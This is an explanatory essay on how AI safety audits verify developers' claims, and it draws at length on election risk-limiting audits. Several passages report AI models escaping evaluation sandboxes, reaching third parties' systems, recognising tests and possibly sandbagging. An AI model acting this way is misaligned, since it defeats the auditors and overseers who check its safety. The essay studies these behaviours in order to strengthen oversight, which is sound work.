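# AI safety audits: what must be checked and disclosed for an audit to count as verification

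## What an AI safety audit is and when it counts as verification

An AI safety audit is an outside party's examination of an AI company's claims about the safety of its models and its own practices. The auditor gathers evidence, checks the claims against a standard, and reports a conclusion to people who cannot inspect the company themselves, such as customers, insurers, legislators and the public. The idea comes from older fields, especially financial auditing, where accountants examine a company's books on behalf of investors. In AI, it applies mainly to developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and systems at a given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier systems as those no more than a year behind the state of the art.

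### What developers claim

Safety claims mostly concern a model's capabilities, its safeguards or the company's procedures. A capability claim is typically that a model cannot do some dangerous thing, or cannot do it well enough to matter. For example, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, did not reach CB-2, its second threshold for biological risk. The blogger thezvi agreed with that decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. A safeguard claim is that the filters, refusals and monitors around a capable model withstand attempts to get past them. A procedural claim is that the company ran a test, held a review or monitored a system when it had promised to.

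OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra contains examples of each. On capability, OpenAI admitted that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems. On safeguards, the company stated that Astra resists jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse) significantly better than its predecessor. On procedure, it described an alignment evaluation (a check on whether the model behaves as its developers intend) that can block a model from internal use.

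Such claims appear in a few standard documents. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do about them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company not to deploy a model of "High" capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends which safeguards are enough, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI therefore decides for itself whether it has kept this commitment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the catastrophic and systemic risks that California and European Union law define.

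A system card describes the tests and safeguards for a particular model. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low rather than very low" because recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain. Risk reports cover several models and the company's own use of them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes its case on misalignment in eight numbered claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the company's threat modelling is "sufficient". The numbering lets an auditor check each claim separately, but the auditor would still need a standard for what counts as "sufficient".

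### Audits and their near relatives

The usual formal definition of an audit comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ERA's *Audit*, a glossary entry from the EU's railway agency, gives it as a systematic, independent and documented process for obtaining objective evidence and evaluating it objectively, to determine how far an object meets the audit criteria. In an AI safety audit, the claim is a statement by the auditee, the company under examination, that could turn out to be false. The criteria are the requirements the auditor checks against, and ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) allow an auditor to draw them from a technical standard, the law or the organisation's own policies. Evidence, according to ERA's *Audit evidence*, consists of records, statements of fact or other information that is relevant to the criteria and verifiable. The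 conclusion is the auditor's reported judgment of how far the evidence supports the claim. It carries a level of assurance, meaning how much confidence the auditor's work justifies, which Brundage and colleagues grade on a four-step scale of AI Assurance Levels.

One example of a procedural claim is OpenAI's statement that it monitors Astra for risky actions and misalignment in all uses where the model acts as an agent, including training and evaluation. To verify it, an auditor would have to check that the monitoring covered every such use. A policy document ordering the monitoring would show only that somebody gave the order, but matching a complete list of training runs against the monitor's logs could reveal an unmonitored run. The auditor's conclusion would state what share of the runs were matched and whether any had gone unmonitored.

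If a developer doesn't disclose what score would cross its threshold, an auditor could confirm every score and still have no basis for confirming the developer's decision. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in exercises with teams of biologists, and graders gave no submission more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. thezvi accepted Anthropic's reading of these results but complained that readers do not know what higher score would have crossed the threshold.

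ISO's definition of an audit includes internal audits, which it calls first-party. Customers or other interested organisations carry out second-party audits, and third-party audits include certification and statutory audits. Writers on frontier AI mostly reserve "audit" for work by third parties, meaning people who are neither the developer nor its customer and have no stake in the result. A self-assessment is a first-party exercise, however thorough and honest it is and whatever tools the company uses. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, for example, includes a review by Claude of the risk assessment, but Claude is the company's own model, so its review does not make the assessment a third-party check.

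A model evaluation is narrower than an audit. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains that researchers typically give a system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. This produces a measurement, and someone must still argue that the measurement supports a safety claim. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic placed its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, where most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Anthropic claimed that the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations is low, which is much broader than the test result. The company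 also noted that the new models voiced suspicion of being under evaluation more often than other recent Claude models. An auditor would have to examine whether the results support the broader claim, as well as checking the percentages.

Red-teaming is a search for failures by people who play the attacker. One successful attack can refute a claim about a safeguard, but an unsuccessful search means little unless one knows how long and how skilfully the team searched. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes a workshop at which OpenAI's Lama Ahmad distinguished red-teaming, which looks for new risks and stress-tests systems, from third-party assessment by subject specialists. OpenAI now counts both independent evaluations and reviews of its own methods as third-party assessment, and says they are meant to confirm safety claims or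 add evidence to them. Either can supply part of an audit.

Certification is formal confirmation that an organisation or product meets a fixed standard. It usually relies on an audit and is limited by what the standard requires. For example, a buyer can learn from a management system certificate that a company follows an orderly process for handling risk, but a company that follows such a process can still produce a dangerous model.

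### Detection and disclosure

An audit can meet all of these definitions, with an independent team, written criteria, files of evidence and a signed conclusion, and still have had almost no chance of catching a false claim. It therefore needs to meet a further test. An audit is substantive to the extent that, if the claim were false, the auditor would probably have found out and the people who rely on the claim would have learned of it.

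The test comes from the economics of accounting. *Measuring Audit Quality* (Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, 2021) quotes the economist Linda DeAngelo's 1981 definition of audit quality as the joint probability that auditors "discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report the breach". The paper also cites a survey in which audit professionals tended to see compliance with auditing standards as the sign of quality. That view is convenient where standards are mature, since compliance is easier to observe than the frauds an auditor missed. It is of little use yet for frontier AI, because the standards are new and few.

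Financial auditors have been accused of failing on both parts of DeAngelo's definition. Rajgopal and colleagues reviewed US Securities and Exchange Commission enforcement releases about 141 companies, as well as 153 shareholder lawsuits that courts had not dismissed. The most common allegation, made in 200 cases, was that the auditor had not gathered enough competent evidence. Auditors were also accused of failing to express an appropriate opinion in 156 cases and of lacking independence from the client in 122. Most of these disputes ended in settlements, so the figures count allegations rather than proven faults.

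Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much each part matters. Let *p* be the chance, before the audit, that the claim is false. Let *d* be the detection probability, the chance that the audit finds the falsehood if there is one, and *r* the chance that the auditor reports what the audit has found. Assume too that there are no false alarms, so that a true claim always receives a clean report. The chance that the claim is false despite a clean report is then:

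*p*(1 − *dr*) / (*p*(1 − *dr*) + 1 − *p*)

Suppose that auditors examine 1,000 claims, of which 200 are false (*p* = 20%). In a weak audit, they detect 30% of the false claims, which is 60, and report half of those, which is 30. The other 170 false claims pass along with the 800 true ones, so about 17.5% of the claims that pass are false. This is close to the original 20%, so the reader learns almost nothing from a pass. In a strong audit, they detect 90% of the false claims and report 95% of those, so only 29 of the 829 claims that pass are false, or about 3.5%. These figures are illustrative; nobody has measured such rates for AI audits.

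| Detection | Reporting | False claims that pass (of 200) | All clean reports | Chance that a passed claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 170 | 970 | 17.5% |
| 30% | 95% | 143 | 943 | 15.2% |
| 90% | 50% | 110 | 910 | 12.1% |
| 90% | 95% | 29 | 829 | 3.5% |

Because *d* and *r* multiply, a high value of one cannot make up for a low value of the other. If an auditor found every false claim but reported only half of them, a clean report would still leave about an 11% chance that the claim is false. Readers also need some idea of both numbers before they can use a clean report. If the auditor does not disclose its methods, its access or the terms of publication, a cautious reader has no reason to move far from 20%.

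The model leaves out false alarms, which real auditors do raise. If the strong auditor also wrongly faulted one true claim in ten, 80 of its 251 adverse reports would be mistaken. This is a good reason to let companies correct factual errors before publication, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. The model also uses a single detection rate, but in practice the rate depends on why a claim is false. An audit that reliably catches honest mistakes may have little chance of catching a company that hides records or an AI model that deliberately underperforms on tests.

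### Why publication by the developer is not enough

Having companies publish everything relevant for outsiders to judge would be cheaper than an audit. Publication does help, since critics find real problems in system cards. But Brundage and colleagues argue that it is not enough on its own, because many of the details are legitimately confidential, the rest take expertise to interpret, and the company has a stake in what outsiders conclude.

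Confidentiality would remain a problem even if every developer were candid. Companies already withhold details of how someone might use a model to make chemical or biological weapons, because those details would help people who want to make them. Brundage and colleagues expect these gaps in disclosure to widen, partly because developers may keep some dangerous systems for internal use, where outsiders can't test them.

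Claude Fable 5.2 is the version of Mythos 5.2 with stricter filters. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic says these safeguards are why it can offer the model to all users. Help Net Security reported that they blocked about 55% fewer requests than the previous version's safeguards, and that Anthropic considers them as robust as before. Both can be true if the filters have become better at distinguishing harmless requests from dangerous ones. But looser filters would also block fewer requests. The published block rates cannot show which explanation is correct, so somebody has to attack both versions and compare the results.

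Experts can also disagree about how to interpret published findings. thezvi disputed Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for speeding up AI research, citing an estimate made days earlier by the evaluation group METR that AI was accelerating such research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. The estimate concerned a different internal model, which thezvi considered reasonably close in capability. Checking this requires information that Anthropic holds. Published documents can also contain errors. In June 2026, Anthropic corrected the summary of a system card, which had given the alignment risk as "low" where the body said "very low".

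The remaining issue is the company's interest in the result. A developer chooses the tests, runs them, decides what to publish and earns money from the release. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early to meet a launch date. Developers do publish some bad news. OpenAI disclosed that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and later added in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. But readers see only the bad news a company chose to publish and cannot estimate the rest, so *r* in the formula is unknown.

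Outside auditors face some of these difficulties too, because they depend on the same immature science of testing. Anka Reuel, a researcher at Stanford University, described it to NPR as "a mess" once evaluations extend from single models to systems of several agents. Poor tests limit the detection probability for claims about what a model can do, no matter who runs the tests. Claims about procedure are less affected, because records can often show whether a review took place or a monitor was running.

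Outside checks on AI companies became a public issue in 2026. In January Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched an institute to promote them. He complained that the companies "write their own rules" (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*). Several incidents followed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists four cases in which Claude models got into third parties' systems from evaluation environments, and testing incidents at OpenAI and Meta in which models reached beyond their test environments. By late September, more than seven in ten US voters preferred candidates who favour stricter limits on AI, and President Trump had endorsed outside auditors in a voluntary accord with six companies (Eastland, *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*). His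 former AI adviser David Sacks had called outside assessments "pseudoscience". The six companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 (CNA, 2026, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). It is still undecided what the auditor must test (National Law Review, *Trump’s AI Accord*), and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, found no deadline for finishing the work.

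## How election audits check a declared result

Election officials can check a declared result with a risk-limiting audit, a hand check of randomly chosen paper ballots. If the reported winner did not really win, the audit has a guaranteed minimum chance of correcting the result. Officials can set that minimum before they start, whereas nobody knows how likely an AI safety audit is to detect a problem. Philip Stark, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced risk-limiting audits in 2007. Colorado has run them routinely across the state since 2017 (Ottoboni, Bernhard and colleagues, *Bernoulli Ballot Polling*, 2018).

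*Auditing Indian Elections* (Mohanty, Akinyokun and colleagues, 2019) defines the outcome to be audited narrowly, as the set of winners, because getting every tally exactly right would be prohibitively expensive, if it is possible at all. Auditors can therefore confirm a result despite some miscounted ballots, as long as they have strong evidence that the errors did not change who won.

### The steps of the audit

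Auditors need a record of the votes that does not depend on the counting software. Rivest and Wack (2006) named this requirement in *On the notion of “software independence” in voting systems*. A voting system is software-independent if an unnoticed change or error in its software cannot undetectably alter the outcome. A paperless touchscreen machine fails this test because its software writes the only record of the votes. A scanner that reads paper ballots passes because people can count the same ballots by hand and catch a wrong total without looking at the scanner's code. Lindeman and Stark (2012), in *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits*, prefer ballots that voters mark themselves to machine-printed records, which they consider weaker evidence, partly because voters may not read them.

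Officials must then keep the ballots safe. If somebody adds, removes or alters ballots before the audit, a hand check will confirm the altered result. Auditors therefore need a compliance audit first, to check that officials followed adequate rules for protecting the ballots. Lindeman and Stark warn that a risk-limiting audit "might be mere theater" without convincing evidence that the ballots are complete and unaltered.

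Most methods also require a ballot manifest, an inventory of every box or batch and the number of ballots in it. Officials have to check the manifest's total against something other than the voting system, such as the register of voters who signed in. Otherwise, a batch that the system missed could be missing from the audit too. In November 2026, Georgia's state officials noticed that about 388 more voters had checked in at Seminole County polling places than the county had reported as casting ballots. The county then found a memory card that nobody had uploaded. The card's votes turned a Democrat's 58-vote lead in a state House race into a 262-vote lead for the Republican, according to IBTimes UK's *That Is Unacceptable*. A hand check of only the ballots in the county's report would have missed the error.

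Auditors count gaps in the ballot inventory against the reported winner. In the procedure that Mohanty and colleagues describe, if the random draw points to a ballot that nobody can find, the auditors treat it as a vote for the loser. Poor record-keeping can therefore make an audit longer or impossible to finish, but it can't help a wrong result pass. According to *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (2026), one common type of audit, with the usual settings, can finish only if the uncertainty about the number of ballots is less than a fifth of the winner's margin.

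Officials should fix the inventory and the reported tallies before they choose the sample. When Georgia audited its June 2026 primary runoff, it published its manifests and the machine tallies for every batch in the state. The Citizen's *Raffensperger Announces Primary Runoff Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Accurate Vote Count* (2026) reports that an official posted a hash of the tallies at the start of the audit. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and any change to the file produces a different string. Outsiders could therefore confirm that nobody had changed the tallies after the audit began.

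Officials draw the sample by rolling ten-sided dice in public, often 20 times, to produce a random number called a seed. A published algorithm turns the seed into a list of ballots or batches to check, and anyone can rerun it to confirm the list. Because nobody can predict the list before the roll, a person who wanted to rig the count would not know which ballots would be checked.

People then read the selected ballots by eye, following rules that officials set beforehand for doubtful marks. They keep drawing ballots until a formula shows that the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough to stop. If it never becomes strong enough, they count every ballot by hand, and that count replaces the reported result.

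### What the risk limit guarantees

The risk limit is the largest chance that the auditors will stop short of a full hand count when the reported outcome is wrong. An outcome is wrong if a full and accurate hand count of the paper ballots would show a different winner. The limit holds whatever caused the error, whether a bug, a badly configured scanner or a hacker who knows exactly how the audit works. An audit with a 5% risk limit has at least a 95% chance of catching a wrong outcome.

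Lindeman and Stark caution that people sometimes mistake the risk limit for the chance that the final result is wrong. That chance also depends on how often reported results are wrong. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 reported results were wrong, the same share as in the earlier example of 1,000 claims, though unrealistically high for elections. Audits with a 5% risk limit would miss at most 10 of them on average. The 800 correct results would all stand, because only a full hand count can overturn a result. On average, at most about 1% of the final results would then be wrong.

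Mohanty and colleagues recommend setting the risk limit in law or regulation. Otherwise, auditors could go easier on a particular contest by raising it.

### A worked example

*BRAVO* (Lindeman, Stark and Yates, 2012) proposed a stopping rule that needs only the reported totals from the voting system. It is a ballot-polling method, so auditors treat the sampled ballots like answers to an opinion poll and do not check how the machine read each one.

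Suppose the machines report 55% of the vote for candidate A and 45% for candidate B, and the risk limit is 5%. The auditors keep a running score, which starts at 1. They multiply it by 1.1 (twice A's reported share) for each ballot that shows a vote for A, and by 0.9 (twice B's share) for each vote for B. If the first four ballots are for A, A, B and A, the score becomes 1.1, 1.21, 1.089 and about 1.198. The auditors confirm A's win when the score reaches 20, which is 1 divided by the risk limit. This takes at least 32 ballots, even if every one is for A.

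With a target of 20, the auditors would wrongly confirm A's win at most 5% of the time, however long they kept drawing. If the election had been a tie, half of the ballots would multiply the score by 1.1 and half by 0.9, so the average multiplier would be 1. The score would then behave like the money of a gambler in a fair game. A gambler who starts with $1 and cannot borrow has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching $20. If B had won, the odds would be worse than fair and the chance would be smaller.

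If the reported shares are correct, the score tends to grow, but slowly. Each ballot adds an average of 0.55 × ln 1.1 + 0.45 × ln 0.9, or about 0.005, to the logarithm of the score. The logarithm of 20 is about 3, so the auditors need about 600 ballots on average. Ottoboni and colleagues give a shortcut for this average:

2 ln(1/*α*) / *m*²

Here *α* is the risk limit and *m* is the margin as a fraction of the vote. A result of 51% to 49% has a fifth of the margin, so it takes 25 times as many ballots, or about 15,000. Auditors should draw two to four times the average to have roughly a 90% chance of finishing with the first sample.

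The number of voters hardly affects how many ballots an audit must check, unless the electorate is small. Lindeman and Stark calculated that checking about 97 of the 13.7 million ballots cast in California in 2008 could have confirmed Barack Obama's win there, with 61% of the vote, at a 10% risk limit.

If the machines got the winner right but the margin wrong, BRAVO still meets its risk limit but can waste a lot of the auditors' work. *ClipAudit* (2017) gives the example of a candidate with a reported 70% of the vote and a true share of 60%. The auditors would probably have to count all 50,000 ballots to confirm that the candidate had won.

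### Comparing ballots with the machine's reading

Auditors need far fewer ballots if the voting system can export its reading of each one, because they can compare that reading with the paper. For A's 10-point win over B to be false, the machines must have counted votes for B as votes for A on at least 5% of all ballots, or made an even larger number of smaller errors. If 5% of all ballots are misread in this way, a random sample of 59 has just under a 5% chance of including none of them.

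Mohanty and colleagues use a slightly more cautious formula, which leaves room for occasional errors. If the auditors find no errors, they need to check about 62 ballots for a 10-point margin and 311 for a 2-point margin. At the 10-point margin, each vote for B that the machine counted for A adds about 68 ballots to the sample.

| Margin | Ballot polling, average sample | Ballot comparison, sample if no errors appear |
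|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 600 | 62 |
| 5 points | 2,400 | 125 |
| 2 points | 15,000 | 311 |
| 1 point | 60,000 | 623 |

These approximate figures assume a two-candidate race, a 5% risk limit and a valid vote on every ballot. Lindeman and Stark published smaller figures because they used a 10% limit. They give 480 ballots for polling at 55% to 45%, and 48 and 240 for comparison at the 10-point and 2-point margins. Moving to a 5% limit adds about 30%, which gives 62 and 312 for comparison and about 620 for polling. The polling figure is a little above 600 because Lindeman and Stark allow for a slightly overstated winning share.

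Ballot comparison audits require more preparation because auditors must be able to match every electronic record to its paper ballot. Many places cannot do this, so they compare whole batches. The manual for Arlo, audit software from VotingWorks, gives sample sizes for a 4-point margin and a 5% risk limit. Ballot comparison requires 170 ballots, and ballot polling requires 3,769. Batch comparison in an election with a million ballots requires 77 batches, or about 25,600 ballots.

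In 2011, the voting system in Merced County, California, could not report how it had read individual ballots, so officials scanned all 7,120 and a doctoral student wrote separate software to interpret the images. The county posted those interpretations online before the audit so that anyone could check that they did not change. Auditors then drew 198 ballots, and all of them matched the posted interpretations, which confirmed the winners at a 10% risk limit.

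### Standards, laws and the 2026 midterms

*Principles and Best Practices for Post-Election Tabulation Audits*, issued in 2018 by a group of election specialists and advocacy organisations, calls for statistically sound audits in which people publicly examine paper ballots that voters could check. It also says that the people who run the election should not set the audit rules or judge the results, and that the audit should be able to correct the official outcome. In *Evidence-Based Elections* (2012), Stark and the computer scientist David Wagner argued that officials should have to give the public convincing evidence that the winners won, and that certifying the voting equipment in advance is not enough. They recommended a compliance audit followed by a risk-limiting audit.

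State laws are often weaker, and many fix the share of ballots to check. Pennsylvania requires each county to recount 2% of its ballots or 2,000, whichever is fewer. The state now also runs a statewide risk-limiting audit, which in November 2026 covered the race for governor, according to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Department of State Begins Risk-Limiting Audit of 2026 General Election* (2026). A fixed share is more than necessary in a statewide landslide and may be far too little in a close local race. Unless the law also specifies when officials must count more ballots, they can find troubling errors and still stop.

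Wyoming's lawmakers required a hand count of 5% of ballots in certain races in 2026, after concerns about the machines. All 23 counties confirmed the machine totals. In Campbell County, the auditors found ten discrepancies and traced all of them to the people counting by hand (Wyoming Public Radio, *23 counties confirm machine tabulator accuracy after hand count audit*, 2026). The check cost around $500 or less in the counties that gave figures. It provides good evidence that the machines count accurately in general, but it does not set an upper limit on the chance that the declared winner of a particular race is wrong.

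Texas used its first statewide risk-limiting audit on its US Senate race (launch covered in Houston Public Media's *Texas Secretary of State launches first-of-its-kind audit of U.S. Senate election*, 2026). The Democrat James Talarico won the race by nearly 1.2 million votes out of about 10 million. With a margin that wide, ballot polling at a 5% risk limit would require checking only about 400 ballots on average. Colorado's officials reported no discrepancies in their audit, according to Focal News' *Colorado's Post-Election Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results, Secretary of State Says* (2026).

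Kansas's closest statewide race, for secretary of state, had a margin of 5,600 votes among 1.119 million voters, or half a percentage point. By the formulas above, a ballot-comparison audit would need about 1,250 ballots and a ballot-polling audit about 240,000. The state ran a close-race audit of its own design, which shifted fewer than 100 votes across three statewide contests. HPPR's *Kansas officials certify November election outcomes after close-race audits tweak totals* (2026) reported that the changes came from voters who had marked their ballots oddly, for example by circling a name.

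### Why a bigger count can be worse evidence

In 2021 the Republican-led Arizona Senate hired Cyber Ninjas, a Florida cybersecurity firm with no experience of election audits, to review the 2020 election in Maricopa County. The firm organised a hand count of about 2.1 million ballots, thousands of times more than most risk-limiting audits need, but few election specialists treated the result as evidence.

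The firm's chief executive had publicly promoted claims that fraud decided the election, and private donors, many of whom supported those claims, paid most of the cost. Observers from the Arizona secretary of state's office reported that the rules changed during the count. The political scientist Barry Burden and Trey Grayson, a former Republican secretary of state of Kentucky, assessed the project in June 2021 and concluded that it met the standards of neither a recount nor an audit. The firm's final count gave Joe Biden 99 more votes than the official result and Donald Trump 261 fewer. The firm also reported dozens of suspicions about how the county had run the election, and the county rejected almost all of them in a reply published in January 2022.

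A risk-limiting audit sets out in advance who will count the ballots, what rules they will follow, and what result will end the audit. Without those commitments, reviewers can count every ballot, confirm the winner and still leave the public with new allegations.

### The dispute over Georgia's ballots

Georgia runs some of the largest risk-limiting audits in the United States. In November 2026, counties hand-counted more than a million ballots in 20 contests, and state officials reported a 99.98% match with the machine count, according to Focal News' *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (2026). But Stark, who invented the method, has long objected to calling Georgia's audits risk-limiting. He argued this as an expert witness for plaintiffs who sued over the state's voting machines.

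Stark objects that the paper ballots may not show what voters chose. Most voters in Georgia choose candidates on a touchscreen, and the machine prints a ballot with a list of their choices and a QR code. Scanners count the votes from the code. Auditors read the printed words, so they would notice if the codes and the words disagreed often enough to matter. But if a hacked or faulty touchscreen printed the wrong name in both places and the voter did not notice, the scanner, the auditors and even a full recount would all count the wrong vote. Stark argues that an audit can't repair an untrustworthy record, so it can't limit the risk of confirming the wrong winner.

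Georgia's officials defend the audits on other grounds. Secretary of State Brad Raffensperger told reporters in May that the process is designed to catch any error large enough to change an outcome, and his elections director stressed that anyone can watch (both quoted in Homan, *Georgia officials kicked off an audit of this month's election*, 2026). The state also hires a company to check images of every ballot. In November, the company found discrepancies in 204 of 4.2 million ballots, only 14 of which were printed by the touchscreen machines (CBS News, *Secretary of State finds few discrepancies in Georgia midterm election ballot audit*, 2026).

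This is strong evidence that Georgia counted its paper ballots accurately. It does not answer Stark's objection, because neither check would detect a misprinted ballot. Answering it would require evidence that enough voters read their printed ballots and report mistakes. Georgia plans to replace the system by the 2028 elections.

### What carries over to AI

An AI auditor can copy much of this procedure. The auditor and the company can agree on the exact claim, and on what would count against it, before anyone sees the results. The auditor can draw a random sample after the company has handed over its records, so nobody can alter the selected items in advance. If the company cannot produce a record the auditor draws, the auditor can count the missing record as a failure.

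These methods suit procedural claims best. For example, to check OpenAI's claim about monitoring GPT-6 Astra, an auditor can take a complete list of training runs and treat each run as a ballot. The auditor can check a sample of runs for monitoring logs, then check every run if too many logs are missing. As in Seminole County, the list should come from a source other than the system under audit.

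Paper ballots are a complete record of a finished event, and a full hand count settles who won. Claims about what a model can do or how it will behave have no equivalent record. Nobody can list every prompt that people might send to a model, so no amount of testing is equivalent to a full recount. An auditor can sample ordinary use and estimate how often the model misbehaves there. But an attacker searches for the rare prompt that works, and a random sample will probably miss it. For a claim such as "this model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon", the auditor therefore cannot calculate a worst-case detection probability the way an election auditor can.

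When the evidence is weak, election auditors count every ballot, whereas AI auditors have no equivalent of a full recount. They can run more tests, but if they remain unsure, they eventually have to report that they could not confirm the claim. Somebody must have decided beforehand whether the company may release the model in that case.

Unlike ballots, models may also react to an audit. A model may recognise a test and behave better than usual, or it may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Either reaction would make the auditor's sample misleading, even if the auditor drew it at random.

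Stark's objection to Georgia's audits also applies to AI companies' test results. An auditor can compare a system card with the company's test logs to confirm that the company reported its scores accurately. But if the test was too weak to bring out a dangerous ability, the logged scores will be too low, and the comparison will not reveal the problem.

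## Setting the claim, the scope and the level of assurance

Before the work begins, the auditor and the company have to agree on what claim the auditor will check, which parts of the company the audit will cover, and how thorough it will be. These choices largely determine the probability that the audit will detect a problem. An auditor can't show that a vague claim is false, and may never look where the problem is if the scope is narrow.

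### Rewriting a vague claim

Suppose a company states that "our model is safe against biological misuse". If testers got dangerous instructions out of the model, the company could reply that the testers were experts, that they used an old version, or that the same instructions were already on the internet. A version that an auditor could check might read:

> From 1 June to 30 November 2026, the company gave people outside its staff access to version 4.2 of the model only with release 12 of its biology filters on. People with no biology training who used the model with those filters on, and had four weeks, $5,000 and any published jailbreak, were at most 10 percentage points more likely to complete a fixed set of harmless stand-in tasks than similar people who had only a search engine.

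The version numbers prevent the company from answering a bad result by pointing to a different model or filter. The auditor can use the dates to decide which logs to ask for. The description of the attacker limits the claim to novices, so the company would need a separate claim about trained virologists. The comparison with a search engine separates what the model adds from what people could have found anyway.

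The auditor and the company also need to agree on what evidence would refute the claim. For the first sentence, one log of an outsider using the model without filters would be enough. The second needs a trial, and small trials are often inconclusive. Suppose that 50 people use the model, 50 use only a search engine, and five in the search group complete the tasks. If five in the model group also succeed, the measured difference is zero and the upper 95% confidence limit on the true difference is about 9.9 points, so the claim just passes. Refuting the claim with the same confidence would take 17 successes in the model group, and any number from 6 to 16 would be inconclusive. The parties can narrow this range by recruiting more people, but they should also decide beforehand what happens if the result falls within it.

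Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose the measures, because a company could otherwise pick a test it knows the model will pass.

The evidence has to match the claim. Many developers use sets of exam questions instead of trials with people. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* describes one of the most common sets, the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems in laboratory procedures. Expert virologists with internet access average 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. A higher score from a model would refute a claim that it lacks this kind of expert knowledge, but would not show whether a novice could turn the model's answers into successful laboratory work.

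Companies' real claims tend to fall between the vague version and the precise one. METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk, which claimed that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 "do not pose a significant risk" of autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophes. Anthropic named the models, included internal and external use, and specified which future models the claim would cover. But it gave no number for "significant", so the reviewers had to judge whether the argument was persuasive.

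### Where the criteria come from

Someone has to justify the 10-point limit in the example. ISO already allows criteria to come from the law, technical standards and company policies. Brundage and colleagues would also accept criteria that experts write for new risks. They know of no generally accepted set of criteria detailed enough for frontier AI, and note that existing regulations contain few substantive safety standards.

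An auditor who turns to the law may find that it holds the company to its own promises. California's SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, as Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53* explains. The framework must describe the developer's thresholds for identifying catastrophic risk, but the developer chooses them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes this as a deliberate trade-off. AI changes so quickly that early rules could lock in measures that do not work, so companies design their own practices and government bodies check the companies' claims about them. New York and Illinois have adopted similar approaches.

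Checking a company against its own promises is still useful, because an auditor with inside access could find out whether the company keeps them. Outsiders find it hard to tell whether the twelve companies that published frameworks in 2025 follow them, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update*.

A company audited only against its own framework can pass by promising little. Suppose one developer promises to test every version of its models for biological risk and tests 97 out of 100. Another promises to test "where appropriate" and tests ten. The auditor would fault the more careful developer. Companies that expect such an audit therefore have a reason to make their promises vaguer or withdraw them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* urged Google DeepMind to make its framework's thresholds measurable and to reverse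 its "backsliding" on commitments to pause.

An auditor can partly correct for this by reporting on the criteria as well as the company's compliance with them. The auditor would compare the framework with its earlier versions and with other developers' frameworks, and state where a promise is too vague to check. SB 53 helps with the first comparison because it requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days.

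A more thorough solution would be for someone other than the company to set the standard. Brundage and colleagues mention proposals for governments to set a maximum level of risk and let private bodies find efficient ways to stay below it. California's governor asked a group of experts to advise by November 2026 on whether the state should define an adequate AI audit, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

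### Four ways to get the scope wrong

An auditor can be right about the system examined but wrong about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four forms of it.

An auditor may examine only the best-behaved system. Developers run many models at once, including test versions, versions for particular customers and internal tools with more permissions than the public product. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that contractors had held 133 million exchanges with its models over eleven months with the bioweapon filters off, as reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An auditor who tested only the public product during those months could have correctly reported that its filters worked. The wording of a claim matters too. Because contractors are not staff, exchanges like these would refute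 a claim about everyone "outside its own staff", but not one about "customers".

Settings can also change after the test. A developer can add a tool, loosen a filter or send some users' requests to another model without altering the model the auditor examined. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages on the social network X. xAI said the cause was a change to the code around the bot, and that this change was live for 16 hours. It said the underlying language model was not the cause. An audit of that model a week earlier would not have revealed the problem. Auditors can reduce this risk by recording the exact settings they tested and checking that the public product uses the same ones.

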